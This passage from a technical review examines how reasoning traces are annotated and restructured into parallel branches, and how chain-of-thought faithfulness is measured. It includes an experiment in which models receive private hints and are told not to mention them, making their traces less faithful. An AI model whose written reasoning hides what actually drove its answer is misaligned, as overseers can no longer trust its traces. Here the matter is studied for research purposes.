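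GPT-5 annotates a trace for ThreadWeaver in one long conversation, so it can see its earlier answers throughout. It carries out six tasks:

1. List the main steps with their line ranges.
2. Divide them into substeps where that makes sense.
3. Find groups of main steps that can run in parallel.
4. Do the same for substeps, but only inside main steps that are not already in a parallel group.
5. Write out the whole structure with line ranges, without placing one parallel group inside another.
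6. Check every branch for dependence on the branches before it, record the reason it passed or failed, and repair the structure if possible.

A script then uses the line ranges to wrap each stretch of text in branch markers. The script doesn't use a language model, so it can't introduce a new misreading of the trace, but it can't correct an earlier one either. The check in task 6 may catch mistakes, but GPT-5 is reviewing its own decisions with its earlier justifications in view, so the check is weaker than a review by another annotator.

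These labels are judgements about the text and may not match what the source model relied on. Yang and colleagues probed models' final layers and could not detect where a parallelisable passage was about to begin. However, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, recovered dependency structure from hidden states, most clearly in the intermediate layers.

### What each system may reorder

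Multiverse and ThreadWeaver can group only adjacent steps, and the groups must follow the original order. ThreadWeaver can also put two dependent steps in one branch and run the next step beside them, for example with steps 5 and 6 in one branch and step 7 in another. Neither system can move step 8 forward to run beside step 5 while leaving steps 6 and 7 in place. This restriction rules out some parallelism but limits the effect of mistakes. If an annotator overlooks a link between two neighbouring steps, they become separate branches but still appear in the order the source model wrote them.

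SPRINT has no such restriction. It assigns each step to a stage, and all the executions in a stage can run at the same time. Biju and colleagues define the stage number as follows:

```
stage(S) = 1                                          if S has no parents
stage(S) = the largest value of stage(P) + e(P)
           over all parents P of S                    otherwise
```

Here e(P) is 1 if the parent has a separate execution and 0 if it is plan-only. A step has to wait for a parent's execution to finish, but not for a plan-only parent, because that parent's text already appears earlier in the same stage's plan.

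Suppose a trace has five steps. S1 is plan-only, S2 and S3 depend on S1, S4 depends on both S2 and S3, and S5 depends on S4. The middle column below gives the stages for this graph. The last column shows what changes if S3 also needs the result of S2.

| Step | Stage | Stage if S3 also depends on S2 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 1 |
| S2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| S3 | 1 + 0 = 1 | larger of 1 + 0 and 1 + 1 = 2 |
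| S4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | larger of 1 + 1 and 2 + 1 = 3 |
| S5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Steps ÷ stages | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | 5/4 = 1.25 |

Within each stage, SPRINT puts all the plans before all the executions. With P for a plan and E for an execution, the graph in the middle column changes the order of the text like this:

```
Source trace:   P1   P2 E2   P3 E3   P4 E4   P5 E5
Restructured:   P1 P2 P3   E2 E3   P4   E4   P5   E5
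```

The source model planned S3 after it had finished S2. Even if every dependency label is correct, the restructured trace makes it look as if the model planned both before starting either.

The effect is larger in Biju and colleagues' own demonstration, which uses a problem about the parabola y = −3x² − 30x − 81. The task is to find the y-coordinate of its vertex, the point where the curve turns. DeepSeek-R1's trace has nine steps:

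1. Identify the coefficients.
2. Check them.
3. Calculate the x-coordinate, −5.
4. Substitute it to get the y-coordinate, −6.
5. Check that calculation.
6. Confirm the answer by completing the square.
7. Confirm it again using calculus.
8. Compare the methods.
9. Check everything once more.

SPRINT groups these steps into three stages. Steps 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 go into the first, step 4 into the second, and steps 5, 8 and 9 into the third. The longest chain of tokens falls by about 12%, from 1,645 to 1,445.

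In the original trace, DeepSeek-R1 found and checked an answer before trying another method. The trace also included a comment that calculus might be overkill. In the restructured version, the model appears to plan three methods from the start. The plan for completing the square still describes it as a way "to confirm", although there is no result yet to confirm.

The calculus step also appears to contain a missed dependence. DeepSeek-R1 used calculus to find that x = −5, then wrote that substituting this value "as before" gives −6, referring to the substitution in step 4. GPT-4o-mini recorded only step 1 as a parent of the calculus step, so SPRINT moved that step ahead of step 4. "As before" now refers to a calculation that comes one stage later. The answer is still correct, and a model could easily redo the substitution, but the text no longer shows where the calculus branch got −6.

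*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CRAFT, a method for improving the quality of traces rather than their speed. CRAFT samples five traces for the same problem and uses a language model to turn each into a graph. It then merges the graphs, removes weakly supported links, and generates a new trace with each step placed after its parents. The resulting steps may be more reliable because several attempts agree on them. But the new trace isn't a record of any one attempt, so it makes little sense to ask whether it preserves the order in which the source model reasoned.

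### A filter that favours missed dependencies

Biju and colleagues discard any trace with fewer than 1.5 steps per stage, because they want training examples with plenty of parallel work. In the five-step example, the graph without a link from S2 to S3 has 1.67 steps per stage, so they keep the trace. With the link, the ratio falls to 1.25 and they discard it. If S3 does depend on S2, the trace therefore enters the training set only if the annotator misses the dependency.

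In the stage formula, each stage number is a maximum over a step's parents, so removing a parent can never raise it. Missing a dependence therefore never makes a trace less likely to pass the filter. Suppose 100 traces all have the five-step structure with the extra link, and the annotator misses that link in 10 of them. The error rate is 10% before filtering and 100% afterwards, because only those 10 traces pass. Invented links, by contrast, make a trace look more sequential and so more likely to fail.

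Real training sets will be less extreme, because many traces have ratios far enough from 1.5 that one link doesn't matter. The parabola trace has a ratio of 3. Adding step 4 as a parent of the calculus step would move that step to the third stage and the comparison of methods to a fourth, but the ratio would still be 9/4 = 2.25. Biju and colleagues kept about 1,700 of their 6,000 traces after removing those with wrong answers and running the pipeline. They don't break down the losses or give an error rate for the links, so the size of the bias is unknown. Removing wrong answers doesn't reduce the bias, because DeepSeek-R1's answer is the same whichever links GPT-4o-mini finds.

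Multiverse and ThreadWeaver set no minimum ratio when they convert traces. A weaker form of the same bias is still possible, because a trace is of little use for teaching parallel reasoning unless the annotator finds at least one parallel group in it. Multiverse reports such groups in over 98% of the traces examined, with an average of seven per trace. ThreadWeaver obtained only 959 training examples from about 53,000 traces, but this doesn't mean that most of its traces were sequential. It discards traces with failed rewrites or formatting errors, whereas Multiverse regenerates conversions that fail its checks.

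Studies of other annotation schemes suggest how often language models mislabel links. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), one person corrected Gemini 3.1 Pro's annotations of 30 traces, and Gemini's F1 score for links was 0.869 against the corrected versions. F1 combines the share of Gemini's links that were right with the share of the right links that it found, and a perfect score is 1. Links with the wrong type also counted as errors, which lowers the score. But the person started from Gemini's answers, and the paper acknowledges that agreement would probably be lower if people annotated the traces from scratch.

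*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports higher agreement. Three experts reviewed 25 traces from AI systems doing scientific work. Their judgements matched the automated annotations 95.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. The 95.7% figure covers both steps and links, so it doesn't separately measure agreement on which steps are independent, the decision that matters most here.

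Even a fairly accurate annotator will make mistakes in many long traces. If it found each real link with probability 0.87 and its errors were independent, it would find all ten links in a ten-link trace only about a quarter of the time.

### Running a check beside the steps that follow it

ThreadWeaver's instructions to GPT-5 include a rule of thumb: "Self-reflection on an intermediate step is often parallelizable with the subsequent steps." If a model calculates a number, checks it and then uses it, the later steps need the number but don't seem to need the check. SPRINT's annotator treated the parabola the same way without an explicit rule, allowing the check of the coefficients to run in parallel with the calculation of the x-coordinate.

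This works in hindsight because DeepSeek-R1's check confirmed that b was −30, so the next calculation used the same value as before. If the check had shown that b was +30, the next calculation would have used the corrected value, and a careful annotator would have recorded a dependence. The same kind of step can therefore look independent or essential depending on its outcome, which an annotator can see but which isn't yet available when a model decides whether to start parallel branches.

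The rule is reasonable as a way to save time. Most checks may well pass, and when one fails, the model can discard the work it did in the meantime. The rule is harder to defend as a description of the source trace, where the model continued only after checking and may have stayed on the same path because of the check. ThreadWeaver defines a step as dependent on another if it uses the other step's output or insight. Learning that a result is correct is arguably an insight, so under this definition the later steps would depend on the check, whereas the rule of thumb treats them as independent.

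ThreadWeaver's instructions also describe different ways of self-reflection as often independent. But two checks that use unrelated methods can still be dependent, because a model may run the second only if it is still in doubt after the first. Boppana and colleagues found that visible doubt carries some information about a model's internal uncertainty. If both checks start together, a reader can no longer tell whether the first resolved the model's doubt.

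Other annotation schemes treat checks differently. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) limits annotation to dependencies that matter for the final answer, and its prompt classes redundant confirmation with parallel lookups and purely stylistic references to earlier rounds. Liu and colleagues use a similarly sparse standard for mathematical reasoning. Their annotator lists a minimal set of earlier steps and does not link two steps merely because they discuss the same object. This suits their aim of measuring influence that the visible logic doesn't explain, but a restructuring pipeline could treat any omitted link as a reason to separate two steps.

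*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) keeps more of this information by giving each link a strength score and a type, such as "meta-reflection" or "repetition". A pipeline using this graph could record that a later step followed a successful check without treating the check as a source of new facts. It would still need a threshold for how strong a link must be before the later step has to wait, but the connection would remain in the graph.

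### Subtasks and trials

Zhang and colleagues also sort the parallel branches in their system, Parason, into subtasks, whose results are all needed, and trials, which are competing attempts. At the join, Parason includes all the trials in the text that follows rather than picking a winner, so the model can also use information from the failed ones.

They illustrate the difference with a puzzle that involves making 24 from 6, 9, 9 and 10. DeepSeek-R1 tried several combinations before it found that 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9 works. Each attempt is easy to check without the others, so they look independent. But shortly before finding the solution, the model had multiplied 9 by 10 and tried dividing the result by 4. It then returned to 90, divided by 6 and added 9. The failed attempt may have led the model to the solution, even though the final calculation doesn't logically depend on it.

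The Parason version of this trace begins with three subtasks: use 6 as a multiplier, try dividing 9 × 10, and look for simpler alternatives. These subtasks don't fit the definition well. The multiplier subtask fails, and the answer doesn't need it. DeepSeek-R1 looked for alternatives only after it had found a solution, but in the restructured version that search may start before there is a solution. Zhang and colleagues adapted the example from a real trace to explain the format, so it doesn't show how often such problems occur in their training data.

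They also estimated how common trials are, using the first 100 problems each from OpenMathReasoning, a dataset of mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a dataset of very difficult questions from many subjects. The table gives the percentage of steps they classified as trials; the rest were subtasks.

| Model | OpenMathReasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | Text classified |
|---|---|---|---|
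| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.5% | 73.8% | Full trace |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.3% | 61.2% | Full trace |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 52.3% | 61.8% | Full trace |
| Kimi-2.6 | 57.0% | 57.9% | Full trace |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 58.1% | 65.5% | Full trace |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 50.6% | Summary |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.1% | 70.1% | Summary |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.6% | 53.1% | Summary |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.6% | 76.1% | Summary |

Trials are more common on Humanity's Last Exam for every model, which supports Zhang and colleagues' view that hard problems involve more exploration. But the difference is less than one percentage point for Kimi-2.6, and the datasets differ in subject as well as difficulty.

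The developers of the four closed models hide the full traces, so Zhang and colleagues classified summaries of them. A summary might leave out brief failed attempts or merge several into one step, and companies may summarise differently. Both the highest and the lowest shares on Humanity's Last Exam come from summaries. The table is therefore a poor basis for comparing closed models with open ones or with each other.

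The shares for open models have a different weakness. Zhang and colleagues split each trace at blank lines, then had an annotator model join the pieces into logical steps. Their prompt told the model to treat an opening "Wait" or "But" as a likely sign of a new subproblem, although these words often introduce a reaction to what came just before. A second prompt was used to classify every step as either a trial or a subtask, with no label for a step that has to run in sequence. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as shares of parallelisable reasoning, but judging by these prompts, they are shares of all the steps. The figure of 65.5% for DeepSeek-V4 suggests that much of its reasoning is exploratory, but doesn't show that the exploratory steps could have run at the same time.

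The result also depends on the choice of units. Yang and colleagues found a much lower share of exploratory branches for DeepSeek-R1, about a fifth. But they counted branches instead of steps and used different problems, so neither result is a fixed property of the model's reasoning.

To train Parason, Zhang and colleagues reused 964 annotated traces from ThreadWeaver. Gemini 3 Flash labelled each parallel group as subtasks or trials. Both labels describe how the branches relate, on the assumption that they can run in parallel. If GPT-5 overlooked a dependence when it annotated a trace for ThreadWeaver, Parason's training data can contain the same mistake.

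## Whether the labelled dependencies match what the model relied on

An annotator can correctly judge that one step doesn't need another but miss that the source model relied on it. In a puzzle where the goal is to make 24, DeepSeek-R1's solution, 90 ÷ 6 + 9, doesn't use its failed attempt to divide 90 by 4, so it has no semantic dependence on that attempt. It may still have a predictive dependence, meaning that the failed attempt influenced what the model wrote later. To check, researchers have to rerun the model without the failed attempt and see what it writes.

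### Measuring what the labels leave out

Liu and colleagues compare the two kinds of dependence across a whole trace. Their annotator, DeepSeek V4 Pro, links each step to a minimal set of parents to form what they call the semantic reasoning graph. They then measure how well the model that wrote the trace predicts each step when given all the earlier steps, only the parents, or only the question.

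The gap between the first context and the last is the step's total dependence on earlier reasoning, and the middle context splits that total in two. With A for the step, H for all the earlier steps, S for the parents and q for the question:

I(A ; H | q) = I(A ; S | q) + I(A ; H∖S | q, S)

The first term on the right is the information the parents provide about the step, and the second is the unexplained dependence from the 20! example. Liu and colleagues add up each term over all the steps and the final answer, then define unfaithfulness as the second total divided by the sum of both totals. A score of 0% means that the labelled parents account for all of the model's dependence on its earlier reasoning, and 100% means that they account for none.

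This example calculation uses invented numbers for the puzzle step "90 ÷ 6 + 9 = 24". The annotator has listed 9 × 10 = 90 as the step's only parent.

| What the model can see | Probability of the step |
|---|---|
| The question and all earlier steps, including the failed division by 4 | 0.40 |
| The question and 9 × 10 = 90 | 0.05 |
| The question alone | 0.02 |

```
Total dependence:     ln(0.40 / 0.02) = ln 20  = 3.00
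From the parent:      ln(0.05 / 0.02) = ln 2.5 = 0.92
Beyond the parent:    ln(0.40 / 0.05) = ln 8   = 2.08
Undisclosed share:    2.08 / 3.00 = 69%
```

The label therefore leaves out 69% of the step's dependence on earlier reasoning. If a pipeline puts the failed division in one branch and the solution in another, the second branch contains a step that the source model would write there only 5% of the time, rather than 40%. The 2.08 covers everything outside the parent, so an experimenter would have to remove the failed division alone to show that it is responsible.

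At each token of a step, Liu and colleagues compare the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary in two contexts. They measure the difference between the two distributions with KL divergence, which is never negative, so a shift counts as dependence whether it makes the written token more or less likely. They skip fixed labels such as "Step 1" and "Reasoning:", which the prompt required. They acknowledge that running the model on a shortened context is an approximation. A trace with missing steps can read oddly, and the gaps themselves may cause some of the change in the model's predictions.

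The choice of annotator makes little difference to the unfaithfulness score. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-6.1 Terra or Gemini 3.8 Flash, the graphs agreed closely, with F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.95, and average unfaithfulness on MATH stayed between 19% and 21%. However, all three annotators could still be making the same mistakes.

### Testing the measure with hidden hints

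To check that the score responds to hidden influences, Liu and colleagues added private information to the prompt and told the model not to mention it. In one version, an expert endorsed the answer that the model had originally given. In another, the model received an outline of subgoals taken from its original response. These are the average unfaithfulness scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B on two sets of mathematics problems and a set of multi-step factual questions called 2WikiMultiHopQA:

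| Dataset | Part scored | No hint | Endorsed answer | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Final answer | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| MATH | Whole trace | 17.7% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Final answer | 2.9% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole trace | 19.7% | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Final answer | 5.5% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole trace | 26.0% | 24.2% | 32.8% |

The endorsed answer raised the score for the final answer but not for the whole trace, while the outline raised the score for the whole trace. Liu and colleagues had predicted this pattern, but the outline raised the score by only about one percentage point on the two mathematics datasets.

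A trace can become less faithful with little visible sign to the reader. In one example, the model had to find the area enclosed by x² + y² − 7 = 2y − 8x + 1, a circle of area 25π. With or without a hint, it rearranged the equation, completed the square, found the radius and calculated the area. The annotator drew the same simple chain as the graph each time. But the unfaithfulness of the whole trace rose from 4.7% without a hint to 17.2% with the endorsed answer and 21.5% with the outline.

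These results are weaker evidence about missed links between steps, the errors that matter most for restructuring. The score measures dependence on earlier steps, but the hints are in the prompt, so they can affect it only indirectly. The score is also a ratio, so the undisclosed share could rise because the labelled parents explain less, even if the model relies no more on unlabelled steps. This could happen if the hint stays in the prompt during scoring, since the model can then predict the answer largely from the prompt.

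Liu and colleagues also reordered the steps of each trace in ways that respected every labelled link. They ranked the orders by unfaithfulness, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The model's own order had an average rank between 0.36 and 0.52, depending on the model and dataset, so it was often no better than the alternatives. This is mildly encouraging for pipelines that reorder steps. However, the score measures only the amount of dependence missing from the labels, and two orders with the same score may be missing different dependencies.

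### Training a model to rely on the labelled steps

The same framework provides a way to train models. Liu and colleagues start with rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which a model answers a set of problems and then learns from its own correct responses. They add a second term to the training objective, which rewards the model for predicting each step from its labelled parents alone:

(1 − α) · log P(trace | full history) + α · log P(trace | labelled parents)

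The weight α is small, between 0.0005 and 0.005. The table gives the unfaithfulness of the whole trace before training, after ordinary training, and after training with the extra term.

| Model and dataset | Before | Ordinary | With extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 17.26% | 19.77% | 19.66% |
| Qwen3-4B, Omni-MATH-2 | 22.05% | 22.10% | 21.83% |
| Qwen3-4B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.93% | 27.57% | 27.54% |
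| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MATH | 19.26% | 19.35% | 18.90% |
| Ministral-3-3B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.37% | 22.00% | 21.71% |

The extra term lowered the score in every row, but by less than half a percentage point, which is smaller than the standard errors of the scores. Liu and colleagues call the improvement relatively modest. On MATH, Qwen3-4B ended up less faithful by this measure than before any training. At a higher learning rate, the MATH score was worse with the extra term than with ordinary training at two of the three values of α tested.

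A combined method, which also removed steps that didn't lead to the answer, did better, bringing Qwen3-4B down to 18.25% on MATH and 20.85% on Omni-MATH-2, although the MATH figure was still above the starting point. That improvement may come partly or entirely from removing steps rather than from the extra term. None of these methods noticeably reduced accuracy compared with ordinary training.

### How much the text reveals about influence

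Annotators can find a predictive dependence only if the text gives some sign of it, and people are poor at spotting such signs. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solve 15 school mathematics problems, then removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later one. Eighty people saw the original traces and, for each of 50 later sentences, picked which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, they were right only about 40% of the time.

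Language models do better than chance at a related task, but not by enough to rely on. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a step's importance by having the model finish the trace 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after. The difference in how often it reached its original answer is the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. In one geometry problem, two sentences that both look like routine self-checks had different effects. The model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", which had no effect on its chance of reaching the answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%.

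Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if it shifted that chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps met this threshold in their main test traces, which came from the small model Qwen3-1.7B. They asked language models to find these steps from the text, and scored them on both how many they found and how many of their picks were right. Sampling noise limits the highest possible score. On problems like those in the training data, the best model without special training scored one ninth of that limit.

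Training helped mostly on traces that ended in a wrong answer, where the trained models reached about half of the limit. On traces with a correct answer, they scored 0.065 to 0.10, against a limit of 0.51 to 0.64. SPRINT trains only on traces with correct answers, so its annotators work with the kind of trace in which important steps were hardest to find.

Du and colleagues measured each step's effect on the final answer, though, and restructuring a trace requires knowing its effect on other steps. These effects can differ even when the annotator is right. Suppose a model is evaluating a long true-or-false expression and would reach the right answer from any point in the trace. A step that evaluates one part of the expression has no advantage, because the model would have evaluated that part anyway, but later steps still use the result. A low advantage therefore doesn't mean that a labelled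 link is wrong.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did measure the influence of one sentence on another. They studied 20 traces that a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote for ten hard mathematics problems, and used two methods:

- Resampling replaces a sentence with one of a different meaning, lets the model continue, and checks how much less often the content of a later sentence appears. This captures indirect effects as well as direct ones.
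- Attention suppression keeps the text as it is but prevents the model from attending to one sentence, then measures how its predictions for each later sentence change. This is meant to isolate direct effects.

In resampling experiments, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt, including backtracking, affected the final answer more than calculations or recalled facts did. This is a problem for annotators that identify a step's parents by looking for the results it uses. A sentence such as "Wait, let me try another method" contains no result, so an annotator could reasonably leave it out of the next calculation's parents, even if the model would not have attempted the calculation without it.

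The two methods' scores for how much one sentence influenced another were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. But the correlation is too low to decide whether two particular steps belong in separate branches, because one method could find a link where the other finds none.

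*ReasoningFlow* compared attention suppression with links that a language model had labelled from the text, using QwQ-32B's traces on competition mathematics problems. The suppression scores predicted the labelled links better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the ones closest to it. The scores and labels had little in common except that both tended to link nearby steps. The labels may miss what QwQ-32B relied on, or the suppression scores may become unreliable over long distances, and the comparison doesn't show which.

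Removing or editing single sentences can also underestimate their influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that edits the model would not have made itself had small and unstable effects compared with resampling, at least in decision-making tasks. It also reports that unmentioned hints can influence a trace through many small effects that build up. Similarly, each sentence in a failed attempt could have little effect on the next attempt even if the whole passage has a large one.

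### Removing knowledge from the model itself

Deleting a step from the text doesn't delete it from the model's parameters, so a model that has memorised the factorisation of 20! could still produce the exponents. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, address this by changing the model instead of the trace. Their procedure has four steps:

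1. Have the model write a trace and give an answer, then split the trace into sentences.
2. Train a copy of the model to make one of those sentences less likely.
3. Check that the copy still answers other questions in the same way.
4. Ask the copy the original question without letting it write a trace, and see whether its answer has changed.

The tests covered four models with up to 8 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions. The changes were fairly precise. On one set of science questions, the changed copies of LLaMA-3-8B kept 98.3% of their answers to other questions, and general accuracy on MMLU went from 63.9% to 63.8%.

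If the answer changes after training to remove the information in a sentence, the sentence expressed something the model had stored and was using. If the answer doesn't change, the trace may be unfaithful, but the training may have failed to remove the right information, or the model may have had another route to the answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their score as a lower bound on faithfulness. They also found that people did not consider the sentences identified as important to be plausible explanations, another sign that influence is hard to judge from the text.

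The method is less useful for the long mathematical traces that restructuring pipelines convert. Zaman and Srivastava point out that it applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, and hard problems often need the trace. It tests the link between a step and the answer, so it also can't show whether two steps were independent.

### Looking for branches inside the model

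If a model treated some of its steps as independent, it might be able to mark them when asked, or its activations might reflect that independence. Yang and colleagues tested both possibilities while developing Multiverse. First, they gave DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a detailed description of the parallel structures they could use. The models marked about 90% fewer of these structures than were implicit in their ordinary traces.

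For the second test, Yang and colleagues trained a probe, a small neural network, on the final-layer activations of three reasoning models with 32 to 70 billion parameters. The probe had to recognise the point just before a group of parallel branches, and it did little better than guessing. Yang and colleagues concluded that the models don't truly understand the parallelism in their traces but produce it from patterns in their training data.

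That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The prompting test shows that the models rarely used an unfamiliar format on request, but the steps in their ordinary traces could still have been independent. The probe's failure shows that one kind of classifier could not find one kind of signal in one layer. The signal may have been in another layer or in a form the classifier couldn't use. The labels also came from analysing the text, and if they marked the wrong places as the start of independent branches, the probe would have performed poorly however much information the activations contained.

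The probe also tested for an internal signal that a series of independent calculations was about to start, which a model doesn't need in order to treat steps independently. For example, a model could work out the exponent of 3 in 20! without using the exponent of 2, even if it had no such signal beforehand.

Zhong and colleagues had more success training simple probes to recover a step's depth in the reasoning graph, the distance between two steps, and whether the steps were directly linked. This doesn't contradict the Multiverse result, because they looked for different information and didn't look only in the final layer. It also doesn't show that the models used the structure. Zhong and colleagues treat that as a separate question, since a probe can find information that plays no part in the model's reasoning.

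Labelled graphs can also be useful without matching what the model relied on. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, a predictor given a trace's graph but none of its text classified answers as correct or incorrect with 65% to 71% accuracy, compared with 58% to 66% for a simpler baseline. The paper identifies which steps mattered most to these predictions, but notes that this explains the predictor, not the language model that wrote the trace.

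### Wording, style or reasoning

An earlier step can help predict a later one even if the reasoning doesn't rely on it. A model that has just written "Let's check" is more likely to write it again, and a model that has named a variable k will probably keep using k. Liu and colleagues' measure compares predictions for exact tokens, so it counts this repetition as dependence on earlier steps. Leaving out the fixed labels removes only the most obvious cases. On MATH, Qwen3-30B-A3B's average unfaithfulness score was 27.8% when it chose its own format and 17.7% when it used the prescribed one. Freer prose may have raised the score by carrying over more wording between steps, but the questions scored and the way of dividing the steps also differed.

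In an example from Levy and colleagues, a trace about a man running sprints contained the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When they removed it, the model no longer wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters" next, and instead began to consider what to find first. Removing an earlier sentence that gave the 60 metres did not have this effect, probably because the figure was also in the question. The filler sentence changed what the model wrote next, but that doesn't mean the calculation depended on it.

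Style can't explain everything, however, because the two self-checks in Du and colleagues' geometry problem had similar wording, but only the one that named point A changed the model's chance of reaching its answer. Bogdan and colleagues' resampling method also matches later sentences by similarity of meaning rather than identical words, which reduces the effect of phrasing but doesn't remove it.

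A test that removes one passage at a time could also miss a real dependency. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 2¹⁸ early in its trace for the 20! problem and calculated the exponent 18 again later. Removing either passage might not change the next step, because the other still supplies the number. The test could then find no dependence on either passage, even if the model needed at least one of them.

For the puzzle of making 24, an experimenter could replace the failed division by 4 with a failed attempt that has the same wording but different numbers. If the probability of the correct step stayed near the invented 0.40, that step would depend mostly on the wording of the failed attempt, and separating the two attempts would lose little. If the probability fell towards 0.05, the content of the failed attempt would have helped the model find the solution, and a restructured trace that put the two attempts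 in independent branches would hide that dependence.

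## Rewriting branches and adding outlines after the fact

After an annotator has sorted a trace into branches, the text still reads as one continuous argument. A later branch may open with "Alternatively" or use a number from an earlier one, and there is no outline of what the branches will do. The second half of the conversion rewrites the branches so that each stands alone, and adds the outlines. Parallel execution requires both edits, because the model can't access the other branches while writing one, and it has to write an outline before it can start any of them. But the edits also add words to the trace that the source model never wrote.

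Here is an invented trace for finding the area of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15. It starts with Heron's formula, which gives the area as the square root of s(s − a)(s − b)(s − c), where a, b and c are the sides and s is half their sum.

```
1  Heron's formula: half of 13 + 14 + 15 is 21.
2  21 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 7056, and the square root is 84.
3  Hmm, I'm not certain of that square root.
4  Alternatively, use the height onto the side of 14.
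5  With the area from before, it would be 2 × 84 ÷ 14 = 12.
6  13² − 12² = 5² and 15² − 12² = 9², and 5 + 9 = 14, so it fits.
```

The model gets 84, expresses doubt about it and tries a second method. It uses the 84 to work out a height of 12, then tests whether that height fits the triangle. Suppose the annotator puts lines 1 to 3 in one branch and lines 4 to 6 in another, but misses that line 5 depends on the result of line 2.

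### Copying the original text back

ThreadWeaver and SPRINT select the original text by line number, so no model has to copy it. In Multiverse, Gemini 2.5 Pro copies it at stage 4. Gemini receives the source trace and a summary of its steps with the parallel groups marked. It goes through the trace sentence by sentence, replacing each summarized step with the original wording and adding any step the summary missed. Yang and colleagues tell it not to omit or merge sentences.

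They then check the copy using the Levenshtein distance d, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another:

relative edit distance = d(original, copy) / max(length of original, length of copy)

If the result is above 0.2, Gemini has to try again. The triangle trace has 307 characters, counting each line break as one. Leaving out the doubt in line 3 takes 42 deletions, so the distance is 42/307, or about 0.14, and the copy passes. Changing the 84 in line 2 to 48 takes two edits, so the distance is below 0.01 and that copy passes too. Swapping the two methods would fail by a wide margin, because most of the text would no longer align with the original. The check is good at catching wholesale rewriting and reordering, but it can miss a small change that alters the meaning. In a trace of 40,000 characters, Gemini could drop a failed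 attempt of nearly 8,000 characters and still pass.

The distance check also comes before the heaviest editing, at stage 5, when Gemini rewrites every branch and adds goals and conclusions. The only later check that Yang and colleagues describe is a grammar check of whether the markers form a valid structure, and in their appendix even that comes before the final rewriting of the branches. Repeating the distance check with the same limit wouldn't work, because Gemini is asked for new wording at stage 5 and most results would fail. But the 0.2 limit applies only to an intermediate draft, so it is weak evidence of how closely the finished training data follows the source.

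### Removing references between branches

At stage 5, Gemini rewrites each branch as a fluent paragraph that makes sense alone. It removes references to other branches and words that imply a sequence, such as "Similarly" or "Alternatively", then adds any missing context. If a branch has more than five sentences, Gemini rewrites the first five together and the rest one at a time. It also deletes the short reasons it gave earlier for treating the branches as independent, so a reader of the finished trace can't check them.

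When Gemini supplies the context a branch is missing, it may also add new mathematics. In the triangle trace, the second branch needs the 84 from the first branch to reach a height of 12. Without it, Gemini could complete the branch by writing and solving an equation for the point where the height meets the base. That derivation would be correct, but it would not have appeared in the source model's trace.

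One of Multiverse's published training examples may contain a replacement like this. It has four branches, each of which adds up the distances from one of four points to the other three. There are only six different distances, so each appears twice. In the first three branches, the calculation of every new distance includes an intermediate sum, such as √(100 + 400) = √500, while repeated distances skip it. One might expect this pattern if the source model had reused its earlier results and Gemini had filled in the calculations. But the source model may have written the shorter calculations itself, and the fourth branch breaks the pattern by including the intermediate sum for two of its three repeated distances. Yang and colleagues print only the converted version, so readers can't tell whether Gemini made such a replacement.

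ThreadWeaver makes much smaller changes. A reviewing model reads one full branch, the five lines before the fork, and part of the preceding branch. The branch under review may refer to the five lines but not to the preceding branch. The reviewer lists the passages to change with a replacement for each, which can be blank, and a program makes the changes. Lian and colleagues tell the reviewer to replace as little as possible and to look for phrases such as "as before", symbols defined only in the other branch, and paraphrases that still rely on that branch. The replacements must not bring in new information from the other branch.

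The reviewer sees only the first and last five lines of the other branch. Branches in the finished data average 541 tokens. If a line holds about 20 tokens, a typical branch has 27 lines and the reviewer sees ten of them. The reviewer could easily miss a result borrowed from the middle, unless the wording reveals the borrowing. The prompt also has room for only one preceding branch, so in a group of three, the reviewer of the third branch may never see the first unless the pipeline repeats the review for each pair.

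In the triangle trace, the reviewer would probably notice "With the area from before" and delete it. Line 5 would then begin "It would be 2 × 84 ÷ 14", with no explanation of where the 84 came from.

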